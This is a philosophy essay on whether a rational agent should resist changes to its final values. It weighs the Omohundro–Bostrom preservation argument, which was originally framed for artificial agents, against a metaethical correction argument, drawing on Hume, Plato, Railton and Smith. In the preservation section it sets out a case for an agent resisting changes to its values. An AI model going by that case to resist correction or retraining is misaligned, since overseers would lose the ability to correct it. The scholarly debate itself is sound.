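# Value change as correction: if values aim at moral truth, should a rational agent resist revising them?

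## Two arguments about changing one's own final values

People can sometimes foresee a change in their values and influence whether it happens. Whether a rational agent should allow such a change is a question for both decision theory, the study of rational choice, and metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and whether anything makes them true. The question is hardest for final values, the things an agent values for their own sake and not only as a means to something else.

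According to the preservation argument, a rational agent should resist changes to its final values because such changes make things worse as judged by the values it already has. According to the correction argument, moral facts determine whether values are correct, so a rational agent would not resist revising its values on good grounds, just as it would not resist correcting a mistaken belief.

### Final values and how they change

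Most people who want money want it for what it buys, so its value to them is instrumental. They may want those purchases for the sake of something else, but their reasons eventually end with a final value, something they care about for its own sake, such as a child's happiness.

*A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 1999) distinguishes final value from intrinsic value, though philosophers have often treated them as the same. A thing has final value if it is valuable as an end, and intrinsic value if its value depends on its internal properties. For example, someone can care about a family's good name for its own sake, even though it consists largely in how other people regard the family, which is hardly an internal property of anything.

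Suppose Nora holds family honour as a final value. She keeps up old obligations, won't tolerate insults to her relatives, and once turned down a good job because it would have embarrassed her parents. She would do all this even if nothing else came of it. Someone offers her an expenses-paid year of wide reading and conversation, and she predicts that by the end she will no longer care about family honour. Should she accept?

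The answer depends partly on what sort of change Nora is predicting, because people use "value change" for different things. Suppose she merely learned that her long feud with the neighbours was making the family look ridiculous, and dropped it. She would have found a better means to the same end, and the preservation argument does not apply to that. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that, to attain its final goals, an intelligent agent will routinely want to change its subgoals in the light of new information.

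Suppose instead that she reads about vendettas, argues with her new friends, and concludes that a family's standing isn't worth anything in itself. She has then given up a final value for reasons she can state.

Or suppose that someone slips her a drug, or that a sect wears her down for months until she cares about nothing but its leader. She has lost an end in this case too, but not because of any consideration against family honour. Dementia can do the same to real people. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, discusses patients who lose their grip on things that used to matter to them, and asks whether people deciding for them should follow their former values or their current perspective.

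It is not always easy to tell whether someone's values changed because of reasons or mere causes. A year of conversation can change them through arguments, but also through charm, tiredness and the wish to be liked by clever people. Parenthood is also hard to classify. Bostrom mentions a person who decides to have a child and predicts that they will come to value the child for its own sake, although they don't particularly value it yet and may not even like children. Arguments don't produce this parent's love, but it would be odd to group the change with the one caused by the drug.

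### The preservation argument

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument. They had artificial agents in mind, but its premises apply to any agent.

1. An agent now holds V as a final value, and it foresees that a certain change would leave it without V.
2. Agents pursue the values they hold at the time they act.
3. So if the change goes ahead, the agent will do less for V afterwards, and V will probably fare worse.
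4. A rational agent judges its options by the final values it holds when it chooses, and this includes options that would alter the agent itself.
5. So a rational agent has a reason to prevent the change, and it will prevent it unless something else it values outweighs that reason.

Nora can picture her later self letting insults pass and forgetting the anniversaries. Judged by her current values, that is a loss. Telling her that she won't mind afterwards is no use, because not minding is what she objects to.

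The premises support the conclusion only with the final "unless". They don't show that a rational agent should *always* resist, though the argument is sometimes put that way. Nora might also value learning for its own sake, or owe something to the friend who made the offer, and either could outweigh the loss of her present value. But if the argument is sound, she must still count that loss as a reason to resist.

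The argument depends mostly on foresight and on premise 4. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves a version of the result for idealised agents that can rewrite their own goals. The proof requires that the agent foresee how the rewriting will affect its later behaviour and that it score the future by its current goals. An agent that scores the future by whatever goals it will have by then has an incentive to give itself a goal that any outcome satisfies. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes premise 4, arguing that dropping a goal isn't instrumentally irrational, because the agent no longer has the goal when it fails to achieve it.

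### The correction argument

The preservation argument applies whether or not V is worth caring about, so it supports keeping a cruel value as much as a kind one. But people who have given up a cruel value usually say they were wrong, not that a stranger with different aims took over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) lists, among the things at stake in the dispute over moral facts, people's belief that they can discover their moral disapproval is misguided, however genuine it is. The correction argument is an attempt to take such admissions of error literally.

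1. To hold something as a final value is to believe that it is valuable for its own sake, or at least to have a concern that answers to such a belief.
2. Beliefs about what is valuable can be true or false, and evidence and argument bear on which they are.
3. A rational agent does not resist updating its beliefs on evidence.
4. When a rational agent changes its beliefs about what is valuable, its final values change to match.
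5. So a rational agent need not resist a change in its final values that comes about through evidence and argument.

This conclusion is narrower than it may seem, since it doesn't support the sect or the man with the drug. Defenders of both arguments can agree that Nora should keep away from them, but they disagree about the books.

Premise 3 comes from the theory of rational belief, whose standard version is Bayesian. A Bayesian describes a person's beliefs by credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. Under conditionalization, the usual rule for changing credences, one's credence in X after learning E becomes one's earlier credence in X given E, or P_new(X) = P_old(X and E) / P_old(E). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains the rule in steps. One first sets the credence in every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then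 scales up the remaining credences by a common factor until they sum to 1.

*Bayesianism* (Metcalf, 2022) gives an example with playing cards. One card from a full pack lies face down. Four of the 52 cards are aces, so a sensible credence that it is an ace is 4/52, or 7.7%. Then someone draws ten of the other cards, and none is an ace. The face-down card can't be any of those ten, so the probability of each drops to zero, and the probability of each of the remaining 42 rises from 1/52 to 1/42. The credence in an ace becomes 4/42, or 9.5%.

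It would be very strange to refuse to look at the ten cards just to keep the figure at 7.7%. A defender of the correction argument would find it just as strange if Nora turned down the year to keep her opinion of family honour from changing.

The rule complicates the comparison partly because it scales credences up by multiplying them, so a credence of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. If Nora gives no credence to the view that family honour is worthless, no evidence she conditionalizes on can lead her to accept it.

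The other consequence is that someone who expects to conditionalize can't also expect the evidence to move her credence, on average, in a direction she can name beforehand. In the face-down card example, if someone draws only one other card and it is an ace, which has a chance of 4 in 52, the credence falls to 3/51, about 5.9%. If the card is anything else, the credence rises to 4/51, about 7.8%. Weighted by their chances, the two results average 7.7%, the same as the starting credence. So Nora's beliefs conflict if she is sure that family honour matters and equally sure that a year of good evidence will persuade her that it doesn't. Perhaps she already doubts it more than she admits. Or perhaps she expects the year to change her mind by some means other than evidence, and then the correction argument doesn't cover her case.

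### Where the correction argument can fail

The main positions in metaethics differ greatly on whether beliefs about value can be true or false. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates this independence with a diamond, which is made of carbon whatever people think, but is worth $1,000 only because people think it is. To a realist, moral facts are like the fact that the diamond is made of carbon. If realists are right, Nora could be wrong about family honour however content she was with it, and the moral facts that the correction argument relies on would exist.

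Error theorists agree that moral judgements aim at the truth but think they are all false, much as an atheist thinks that claims about God's love are false. An error theorist can grant that Nora would be giving up a false belief. But by the same reasoning, she ought to give up the rest of her moral beliefs too, and any new moral value she adopted would rest on another falsehood. Replacing one value with another would therefore not be the improvement that the correction argument was supposed to describe.

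Constructivists hold that there are moral truths, but that they depend on "what rational agents would agree to under some specified conditions of choice" (*Constructivism in Metaethics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011). On this view, Nora can still be mistaken, because what she now thinks may differ from what she would agree to under those conditions. How much correction the view allows depends on the conditions, which constructivists specify differently.

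Expressivists reject the argument's opening premise. They think a moral judgement expresses an attitude of approval or disapproval rather than describing a moral fact. In A. J. Ayer's early version, "Stealing money is wrong" amounts to little more than "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. Later expressivists are subtler. Van Roojen (2015) writes in *Expressivism* that most of them are quasi-realists, who aim to vindicate ordinary moral practice while still holding that moral sentences express attitudes. If they can justify talk of moral error, there may be an expressivist version of the correction argument. That version can't simply apply the rules for updating beliefs, though, because on this view a value isn't a belief in the ordinary sense.

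Moral facts would not be enough either unless motivation also followed belief. Motivational internalists think a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation with it, at least in a rational person. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Judgment and Motivation* gives the example of someone who believes they should drive a friend to the airport and feels some pull to do it, even if they end up inventing an excuse. Externalists think this pull is usual but not necessary, and that a sufficiently depressed or wicked person might make the judgement sincerely and feel nothing. If externalists are right, Nora could finish her year persuaded that family honour is empty and go on caring about it as before, so her value would survive uncorrected.

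In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton defends objective moral facts and thinks that current moralities "could be wrong in quite general ways", as the correction argument requires. But he also describes a character, adapted from David Hume, who knows which acts are just, uses that knowledge in his scheming, and asks "But what is that to me?" Railton sees no failure of understanding in this character. He concludes that what a person values is distinct from how they assess the world by a standard they recognise as genuine. If he is right, one can be a realist about morality and still think that the correction argument fails at premise 4.

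Michael Smith called a general form of this difficulty "the moral problem". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012) describes it as a tension between three plausible claims: moral judgements express beliefs about moral facts; moral judgements motivate; and, as Hume thought, belief cannot motivate without an accompanying desire. The correction argument needs something close to the first two, so its defenders have to explain how they would deal with Hume's claim. Some realists argue that some beliefs can motivate on their own, as the belief that something is going to hurt seems to.

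The premise that rational agents don't resist updating on evidence seems obvious for playing cards, but the reason may not carry over to values. A person who learns more about the cards can place bets that better serve the aims she already had. If Nora learns that family honour is worthless, the aims themselves change, and the new belief does not help her pursue the old ones. To say that she is better off for knowing the truth is to assume that she cares about the truth of her values as well as about the things she values. She may, but an agent that cared only about family honour would have no such reason to investigate whether it is worthless.

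Suppose, though, that underneath everything else Nora has always wanted to care about whatever is really worth caring about, and that family honour was her best guess at what that was. Then when she gives it up, she keeps her deepest value and changes her mind about what it requires, so it's doubtful that any final value has changed. Bostrom similarly notes that people obviously want their beliefs about their own final values to be able to change, and that this is different from changing the values themselves. On this description the correction argument succeeds, but Nora's case is no longer a counterexample to the preservation argument, because her final value is the same at the end of the year as at the beginning. To disagree directly with the preservation argument, its opponent has to say that family honour was a final value for her, that she really lost it, and that she had no reason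 to prevent the loss.

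## Is valuing a kind of judging? From Plato to the two directions of fit

The correction argument starts by tying final values to beliefs about what is valuable. This is a version of an old idea, called the guise of the good, that whatever people want, they want because it seems good to them. If that is true, bad values are mistakes. In the eighteenth century, David Hume objected that wanting something isn't a way of representing it, so a want contains nothing that could be mistaken.

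The hard case for the guise of the good is a person who wants what they judge worthless. Suppose Nora finishes her year of reading convinced that a family's standing is worth nothing in itself. Then a stranger at a wedding jokes about her grandfather, and she badly wants to make him take it back, even though she doesn't think an apology would be worth anything.

### Plato: nobody desires the bad

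In Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Meno proposes that virtue is desiring honourable things and being able to get them. Socrates asks whether some people desire bad things. Meno says they do. Some of them think the bad things are good, he says, while others know they are bad and desire them anyway.

The first group gives Socrates little trouble. They desire what they suppose to be good and are wrong about what it is, so what they really desire is the good. His argument about the second group has more steps:

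1. People who know that a thing harms whoever has it know that it will harm them.
2. They also think that harm makes people miserable, and that miserable people are unfortunate.
3. Nobody wants to be miserable and unfortunate.
4. So nobody desires what they know to be bad.

Socrates concludes that everyone desires good things, and that in this respect "one man is no better than another". On this view, every bad desire rests on a false belief, and learning the truth corrects the desire.

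The step from 3 to 4 is weak. Someone who drinks knowing that he will be ill in the morning wants the drink but not the illness. The argument shows at most that nobody wants misery for its own sake. It also deals only with what is bad for the person who desires it, so it doesn't cover a cruel man who expects to benefit from his cruelty.

Even if the argument were sound, it would support the correction argument less than it seems to. The people Socrates describes all want to be well off, and they still want that after he corrects them. They have changed their minds about what will make them well off, which is a change in means, and the preservation argument allows that. Plato would have to say that some part of Nora, at the wedding, still believes the apology would do her good. That is probably true of many people in her position, but it is hard to see why it must be true of all of them.

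### Hume: a passion has nothing to be wrong about

Hume argues in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that passions, among which he counts desires, cannot be true or false. A belief is false when it fails to match what it represents, but Hume thinks a passion represents nothing. When he is angry, he says, his anger no more refers to anything else than does his being thirsty, sick, or more than five feet tall, so it can no more be false than his height can. He accepts the consequence that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger.

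Hume does allow passions to be unreasonable in a loose sense, when they rest on a false belief about what exists or what causes what. He may want a piece of fruit because he thinks it delicious, but "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases". He still likes delicious things, though, and that liking made him want the fruit. Nora's anger would cease in the same way if she learned that the stranger had been joking about someone else's grandfather. But learning that family honour is worthless would not be learning a fact about what exists or what causes what.

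Hume also argues that reason cannot move anyone by itself. Reasoning, he says, either compares ideas, as in arithmetic, or discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes, and the sum alone would not make him pay. Similarly, the fact that one thing causes another matters to people only if they care about at least one of them.

Later in the *Treatise*, Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, applies this to morality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* calls the result the Influence Argument:

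1. Moral distinctions can influence what people do.
2. Reason alone cannot.
3. So moral distinctions are not the product of reason alone.

Hume considers the reply that people can make a "mistake of right" as well as a mistake of fact. He answers that such a mistake presupposes a real right and wrong that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. That is a good answer to his target, philosophers who think immorality *consists* in false judgement, but a moral realist can agree with it. Hume's other demand is harder for the realist to meet. He writes, "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it", and so requires anyone who thinks that moral truths bind every rational mind to show that knowing them moves every such mind. He doubts that anyone can show this without appealing to experience.

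He also explains why valuing can feel so much like judging. Some passions, such as benevolence, love of life and kindness to children, are usually calm, and people mistake them for conclusions of reason because reasoning is calm too. Nora's old concern for her family may have felt like a settled opinion only because it was calm.

### Price's reply

Richard Price was a Welsh dissenting minister who edited Thomas Bayes's essay on probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Price* (2019) presents him as one of the rationalists who opposed Hume. Price thought that people approve of an action because they see that it is right, and that Hume had the order backwards. He also thought that seeing this moves them, since "an affection or inclination to rectitude cannot be separated from the view of it".

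The rival theory's most intolerable implication, to him, was that if human feelings had been different, people would have had a different moral sense, no better or worse than the present one. A defender of the correction argument shares this complaint, because replacing one set of values with another cannot be a correction if no set is better or worse than another.

As a reply to Hume, though, this is close to assertion. Price says no one could conceivably see what ought to be done and lack any motive to do it, but many people find this easy to conceive. On the encyclopedia's more careful reconstruction, to judge that one ought to do something is to think there are decisive reasons to do it, and anyone whom this thought fails to move is to that extent irrational. If so, the person Hume describes, who knows what virtue is but is unmoved by it, can exist but is not fully rational.

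Price never claimed that all desires are judgements. In his *A Review of the Principal Questions in Morals* (1758, put into modern English by Jonathan Bennett in 2008), an agent can think an action evil and do it anyway because other motives are strong and pressing. This shows only that the agent's love of virtue is weaker than some other motive. At the wedding, Nora's new judgement would give her a motive to let the joke pass, but her desire for an apology would remain, since nothing in Price's view removes it. Price supports the claim that new moral beliefs bring new motives, but the correction argument also needs old values to disappear when the beliefs behind them do.

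### Direction of fit

Hume's comparison of anger with height was poor because anger is usually directed at someone. Likewise, a desire is always for something. Baker (2014), in *The Abductive Case for Humeanism over Quasi-Perceptual Theories of Desire*, explains that modern Humeans admit this. They say that a desire has a content but does not present that content as true. Baker compares "The door is closed" with "Close the door!" Both are about the door being closed. If the door turns out to be open, the statement is false, but nothing is wrong with the command.

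The usual source for this contrast is Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). She imagines a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, he changes the list (*Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, "Intention"). A shopper who finds margarine in his basket but butter on his list changes what is in the basket. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. Anscombe's own subject was intentional action, and Frost (2012) develops her contrast as one between mistakes in judgement and mistakes in performance.

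Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, used the contrast to defend Hume, and explained it in terms of dispositions. A belief that *p* tends to disappear when its holder perceives that not-*p*, whereas a desire that *p* tends to survive that perception and disposes its holder to bring *p* about. Suppose Nora, before her year away, believed that the neighbours respected her family, and also wanted them to. She then overhears them laughing. She stops believing that they respect her family, but she still wants them to, so she goes round to have a word with them.

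Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, doubts that dispositions correctly separate beliefs from desires. Someone at the top of a tower can see that the floor is solid and still believe they will fall. Desires, meanwhile, sometimes change in response to the facts. Law cites Amartya Sen's report that Indian women rated their own health higher than men rated theirs, though the women's health was no better. Sen suggests that the women had stopped wanting care they knew they wouldn't get.

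Others state the contrast as a norm. In Mark Platts's version, which Law quotes, people *should* discard false beliefs, but the fact that a desire is unfulfilled is no reason to discard it. This version fits the tower example better, since the belief there is plainly defective.

The Humean can now argue against the correction argument as follows:

1. Beliefs have to fit the world.
2. Motivating states, such as desires, have the world fit them.
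3. No single state can have both directions of fit.
4. So no belief is a motivating state.

If Nora's concern for family honour was a motivating state, it was never a belief, and the evidence she met during her year could not have shown it to be false. That evidence could only have changed beliefs that happened to accompany the concern. Neil Sinhababu defends a stronger Humean thesis, that reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among the premises. If he is right, reasoning cannot change a final value that rests on no other desire. Nora might still lose such a value, but the loss would be more like the effect of the drug than the effect of an argument.

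A desire that *p* is not at fault merely because *p* is false, but the correction argument doesn't assume that it is. Its premise is that caring about family honour is at fault if family honour *isn't worth caring about*, which is a different proposition from the one about what the neighbours think. To answer the argument, the Humean has to add that a desire involves no claim about the worth of its object, and the shopping list doesn't establish that.

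### Beliefs that are also desires

One way to use the gap is to reject the third premise. In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Alex Gregory defends the view that to desire to do something just is to believe that one has a reason to do it, where a reason is anything that counts in favour. The same state then represents the proposition that one has a reason to act as true, and the proposition that one acts as something to be made true. Since these are different propositions, the state doesn't have both directions of fit toward either of them.

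Law thinks that a state could have both directions of fit toward even a single proposition, because different norms govern the two directions. If someone offers a fortune to anyone who can believe that pixies are marching along the wall, the evidence is a reason to drop the belief and the money is a reason to keep it. The example shows that two kinds of norm can apply to one state, but not that any belief motivates, since believing in the pixies needn't make anyone want anything.

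If Gregory is right that a desire is a belief, changing the belief changes the desire, which gives the correction argument much of what it needs. He points out that desires respond to evidence. For example, a person may stop wanting to vote Conservative on learning that there is no good reason to. But Hume could also explain this case if the voter has learned that the party won't deliver what she wants. To count against Hume, the example would need a voter whose desire to vote Conservative served no further aim.

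The view implies that if Nora wants the apology at the wedding, she believes she has some reason to get it. She may believe this because getting it would feel good, in which case she doesn't think it wholly worthless. Or she may have only a hot feeling, not a desire. Gregory treats hunger in this way, separating the feeling in the stomach from the desire to eat, since someone on a religious fast may have the first without the second. But Nora is already crossing the room towards the stranger, which makes it difficult to deny that she wants something from him. The remaining possibility is that she holds two contradictory beliefs, as people often do. Reflection ought then to resolve the contradiction, just as the correction argument says. All three descriptions avoid the case as Plato did, by denying that she both wants the apology and consistently judges it worthless.

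Gregory's view also implies that an agent could have its values corrected and go on behaving as before. His example is Sally, a smoker who knows she has good reason to quit but doesn't. He says that she wants to quit but that her desire fails to motivate her, much as beer can inebriate but doesn't always do so. He sets aside the best-known formal objection to views of this kind, which David Lewis published in 1988.

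### Oddie's appearances of value

Graham Oddie proposed in 2005 that desires are appearances of value, as perceptions are appearances of fact, and his *Desire and the Good* (2017) again defends the view that desires are essentially evaluative. Something can appear to be so without our believing it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. Similarly, on Oddie's view, the apology looks worth having to Nora although she knows it isn't. This describes her better than Plato's or Gregory's account does, because she can sincerely judge that the apology isn't worth having and still want it, without holding contradictory beliefs.

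The view that desires are appearances of value also allows Nora's desire to be mistaken, since an appearance can be accurate or misleading. But it undermines the fourth premise of the correction argument, that a rational agent's final values change to match its beliefs about value. Someone who knows that two lines are equal isn't irrational because the lines still look unequal. If final values are appearances, a perfectly rational Nora could likewise correct every belief she has about family honour and still want it for its own sake.

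A defender could reply that the agent's final values are what she judges valuable, and that leftover desires don't count. This would save the premise, but those judgements would then have to guide what she does. Baker points out that "Smoking is not at all good, but I intend to smoke" is odd but intelligible. "It is raining, but I don't believe it" is much stranger. If intentions, like desires, can go against judgement, it is not clear that her judgements guide what she does.

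Oddie's positive argument is that a desired thing has a "magnetic appeal" and presents itself as needing to be pursued, and that the good just is what needs to be pursued. Baker calls this a pun on "need", since someone who says "I need a beer" after work isn't reporting a requirement of reason. McCormack (2022) raises a different problem for the comparison between desire and perception. What a person sees normally depends on what is in front of them, but desires are typically for things that haven't happened. A desired apology, for example, doesn't exist yet, so its value can't be affecting the person who desires it. McCormack thinks defenders of the view have not dealt with this problem adequately, and offers a new account that is meant to.

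Direction of fit doesn't settle the matter against Oddie either. According to the *Introduction* to Julien Deonna and Federico Lauria's edited collection *The Nature of Desire* (2017), most interpretations of direction of fit rely on the idea that to desire something is to be motivated to get it. Oddie disputes that idea, so the Humean can't assume it when arguing against him.

Baker concludes that neither side explains practical reasoning better overall. The guise of the good offers a simple explanation of how a person's ultimate ends can be mistaken. But if every desire represents its object as good, infants and animals seem to need the concept of goodness before they can want anything. Humeans avoid that problem but have a harder time explaining what is wrong with a worthless end.

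They can do some of that without turning desires into beliefs or appearances. As Baker notes, a Humean can accept goodness as a *standard* for desires while denying that desires represent anything as good. Nora's desire would then fall short of the standard without being false. If she is rational, she won't act on it once she knows she ought not to. Smith holds such a view, and explains goodness itself by what a fully rational and perfectly informed agent would desire.

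## Ideal advisers: value as what a better-informed self would want, from 1952

If goodness depends on what an idealised person would want, people can have mistaken values even without mind-independent moral facts. What Nora wants now may differ from what she would want if she knew more and thought more clearly. So someone who doubts moral realism can still use the correction argument, as long as there is a definite answer to what Nora would want under those conditions.

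The idealisation allows a person's values to be mistaken. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) describes a crude relativism on which a thing is wrong for you if and only if you disapprove of it. If that were true, Nora couldn't be wrong about family honour while she approved of it, and a year of reading could at most replace one correct attitude with another.

### Firth's observer and Brandt's therapy

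Roderick Firth proposed in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. An ideal observer knows all the non-ethical facts and can imagine them all vividly at once. The observer has no stake in the matter, feels no special passion for anyone involved, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. No such observer has to exist. Firth limited the observer's knowledge to non-ethical facts because an observer who already knew which acts were right would make the definition circular.

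On this theory, people's values go wrong through ignorance, weak imagination or favouritism. Nora's concern for her own family's standing looks like favouritism, since the observer would care no more about her family than about her neighbours. But the observer might approve of everyone being loyal to their own relatives, so she isn't obviously wrong.

Because the ideal observer is the same for everybody, Nora and a cousin who quarrel over the feud really do disagree about how that observer would react. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory on this ground. This defence works only if all ideal observers would react alike. If two of them could know everything and still react differently, neither Nora nor her cousin would be right.

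Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), replaced the impartial stranger with the person whose desires are being tested. In his test, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, the person confronts a desire by repeatedly bringing the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. The desire is rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would fade.

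Brandt mainly wanted to identify desires that rest on false beliefs or odd childhood associations. Suppose that when Nora was six, her grandmother wept for a day because a shopkeeper had slighted the family, and slights have felt like disasters to Nora ever since. As an adult, whenever she feels this way, she deliberately pictures the last twenty slights and how little came of them. If her concern for family honour would eventually fade as a result, it is irrational by Brandt's test.

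In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper objects that this is conditioning, not reasoning. At best, Piper thinks, it separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones. This is a serious problem for the correction argument, which was supposed to cover Nora's books but not the drug. If her concern simply wears out through repetition, its loss partly resembles both.

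Brandt did insist that a desire is irrational only so far as the exercise would *actually* diminish it. Piper answers that this is no real restriction, because we can still only conceive of what would happen under therapy that nobody undergoes. This seems to overlook the difference between what would happen and what could conceivably happen. A wine glass that would break if dropped differs from a steel cup that could conceivably break, even if nobody ever drops either. But Brandt's restriction doesn't answer the first objection, since a drug would actually diminish desires too.

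### Railton's adviser

Brandt asked which of a person's desires would survive fuller information, whereas Railton asks what the person's informed self would want *for* them. Railton imagines giving an ordinary person, A, unlimited powers of imagination, complete knowledge of A's psychology, history and circumstances, and perfect skill in fitting means to ends. He calls the resulting person A-plus. On his account, what is good for A is what A-plus would want A to want or seek if A-plus were about to step into A's place.

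The last condition matters because A-plus is in a very different position from A. A-plus has nothing left to learn and so has no wish to learn anything, but may very much want A to learn.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, though he can't tell, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his better-informed self, would know this and want him to want clear liquids. Railton adds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and situation, not because Lonnie-Plus wants him to want them. Those facts also explain what Lonnie-Plus wants. This is why Railton calls himself a realist, even though this kind of value exists only because humans do.

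Nora's case could go like this:

1. Nora-Plus starts with everything Nora cares about, including family honour, her parents and her work. The idealisation adds knowledge and skill but no new ends.
2. She knows how the concern for honour took hold of Nora, what the job she turned down would have been like, and that her parents would have got over their embarrassment in a month. She can also imagine the life after the year of reading as vividly as Nora experiences her present one. It has fewer feuds, easier cousins, and some loneliness on the old anniversaries.
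3. Suppose that, knowing all this, she would not want to care about family honour for its own sake if she were in Nora's place. She would want to love these people and let their reputation look after itself.
4. Then family honour is not, for its own sake, part of Nora's good. Nora's present desire for it is a mistake in the same sense as Lonnie's craving for milk.
5. If the year would change the desire at a bearable cost, Nora-Plus would want Nora to accept the offer.

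On Railton's view, Nora seems to have a reason to accept, because reasons come from a person's own ends, and Nora-Plus formed her advice from Nora's ends and the facts. Railton also thinks that people who became vividly convinced that full reflection didn't support a desire would usually feel that this counted against acting on it. So Nora would probably feel some pull towards the books.

But step 3 was a supposition, and Railton's theory doesn't guarantee it. Nora-Plus might value family honour even more once she knew what it had done for four generations. Or she might not value it herself but still want Nora to keep valuing it, because Nora would be miserable otherwise. In that case Nora's values would differ from those of her better-informed self, but Nora would not be making a mistake.

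Railton also says that the adjustment of desire to belief may be "merely psychological" and not something reason requires. Nora could learn what Nora-Plus wants for her and not care, without being irrational. If she does care, her respect for her own informed judgement is one of her present values, and it competes with family honour. That is consistent with the preservation argument, on which other values might outweigh the one under threat. Railton has explained how Nora could be wrong about her good, but he hasn't shown that she has no reason to mind the loss.

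She can't consult Nora-Plus. Railton thinks people approach their real interests mostly by trial and error. Lonnie drinks the milk, feels worse, then happens to buy a 7-Up and feels better. After several such trips he wants clear drinks whenever he is ill, perhaps without knowing why. A year among people who don't care about family honour might teach Nora in the same way. But Railton grants that someone can live a whole life without noticing some of their most basic interests.

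All of this concerns what is good for Nora, which may not be morally good. Railton accepts that some people could be built so that cruel things are in their interest, but he judges moral rightness by what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally. The feud might fail that test and still be good for Nora. Like the knave who asks what justice is to him, she might then have no reason to care that it fails.

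### Lewis's imagination and Smith's convergence

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis proposed an account that requires less knowledge. He held that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, meaning the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. For Lewis, to value a thing is to desire to desire it. A thoughtful addict desires the drug but doesn't value it, because he wishes he didn't want it.

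This fits Nora at the wedding rather well. She wants the stranger's apology but would be glad not to want it, so she desires it but doesn't value it. The errors Lewis has in mind are failures of imagination. If Nora has never properly imagined life without family honour, she might value different things once she had.

Lewis didn't settle who "we" are. If people's dispositions differ enough, what is a value for Nora's people may not be one for her new friends. Even if all humans agree, they could have had different dispositions, and then other things would have been values. Richard Price had made the same complaint about theories that base morality on human feeling, and Lewis took it seriously. He allowed that there may be no values in the strict sense, though some things come close enough to be called values loosely.

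Michael Smith wanted to rule out this contingency. His book *The Moral Problem* (1994) defines the desirable as what people would desire if their desires were immune to reasoned criticism. Smith (2024) restates the conditions for this immunity in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*. The person must know which means lead to which ends and must have imagined the outcomes vividly, and their desires must be suitably general and form a coherent, unified set.

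Like Railton, Smith treats the idealised self as an adviser, not a model to copy. Someone who longs for a chocolate may need a painful effort to choose an apple instead. Their ideal self would eat the apple without effort, but would not want the actual person to eat it if the pain outweighed the benefit.

Nora could meet the conditions so far, since her desires might be general, coherent and well informed, with family honour at the centre. Smith therefore added the condition that all possible people whose desires were immune to reasoned criticism would converge on the same desires. He included merely possible people because, if all actual people happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would be an accident, and people in another possible world might all want something else.

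Smith expected argument to produce the convergence. As people reason about what is desirable, their beliefs change, and if they are coherent, their desires change too. This is the fourth premise of the correction argument, presented as a requirement of coherence. Nora's concern for family honour would be a mistake if it were not among the desires everyone would finally agree on, however well it fitted with the rest of what she wants now. If Smith was right about convergence, the correction argument has a single standard for everyone and needs no moral facts beyond those ideal reasoning would generate.

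### Can one adviser take in every life?

J. David Velleman, in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), pointed out that people can represent the same facts in many ways, and that these representations motivate them differently. One friend describes Nora's Sunday visits to an elderly uncle as loyalty to a man who once fed the family. Another describes them as a performance for people who stopped watching years ago. Both descriptions may be accurate and vivid, so asking for an "ideally vivid" one doesn't tell us which to use.

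The best reply is to count only the desires that would survive every accurate presentation. If a desire would survive some presentations but not others, the theory gives no single answer. Railton allows for this, since he accepts that an adviser might find several sets of wants equally appealing, so that more than one option is best. That is harmless if Nora is choosing between careers, but less so if the question is whether her deepest concern is an error.

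David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubted that anyone could be the adviser. Sobel's example from 1994, repeated in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009), is the first kiss. To compare all of a person's possible first kisses, the adviser would have to know what each is like. But after the first few, the adviser can no longer experience a kiss as someone who has never kissed anybody. Sobel also considered giving the adviser amnesia between experiences and restoring all the memories at the end, but it is hard to see why someone who suddenly remembers thousands of lives should be a good judge of any of them.

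Rosati (1995) added that appreciating a life takes a certain character. Suppose appreciating a contemplative life takes patience, and appreciating a gambler's life takes a taste for risk. An adviser who could fully appreciate both might be so unlike Nora that Nora has no reason to defer to her.

One partial answer is that Nora needs to compare only two lives, which people do all the time. Someone who left a strict religious community at thirty can say a good deal about life both inside and outside it. Railton's answer is more theoretical. If psychologists knew in general how desires vary with beliefs, they could work out how information would change Nora's desires without supposing that anyone has lived all the lives. Nora-Plus would then be only a convenient way of describing those changes.

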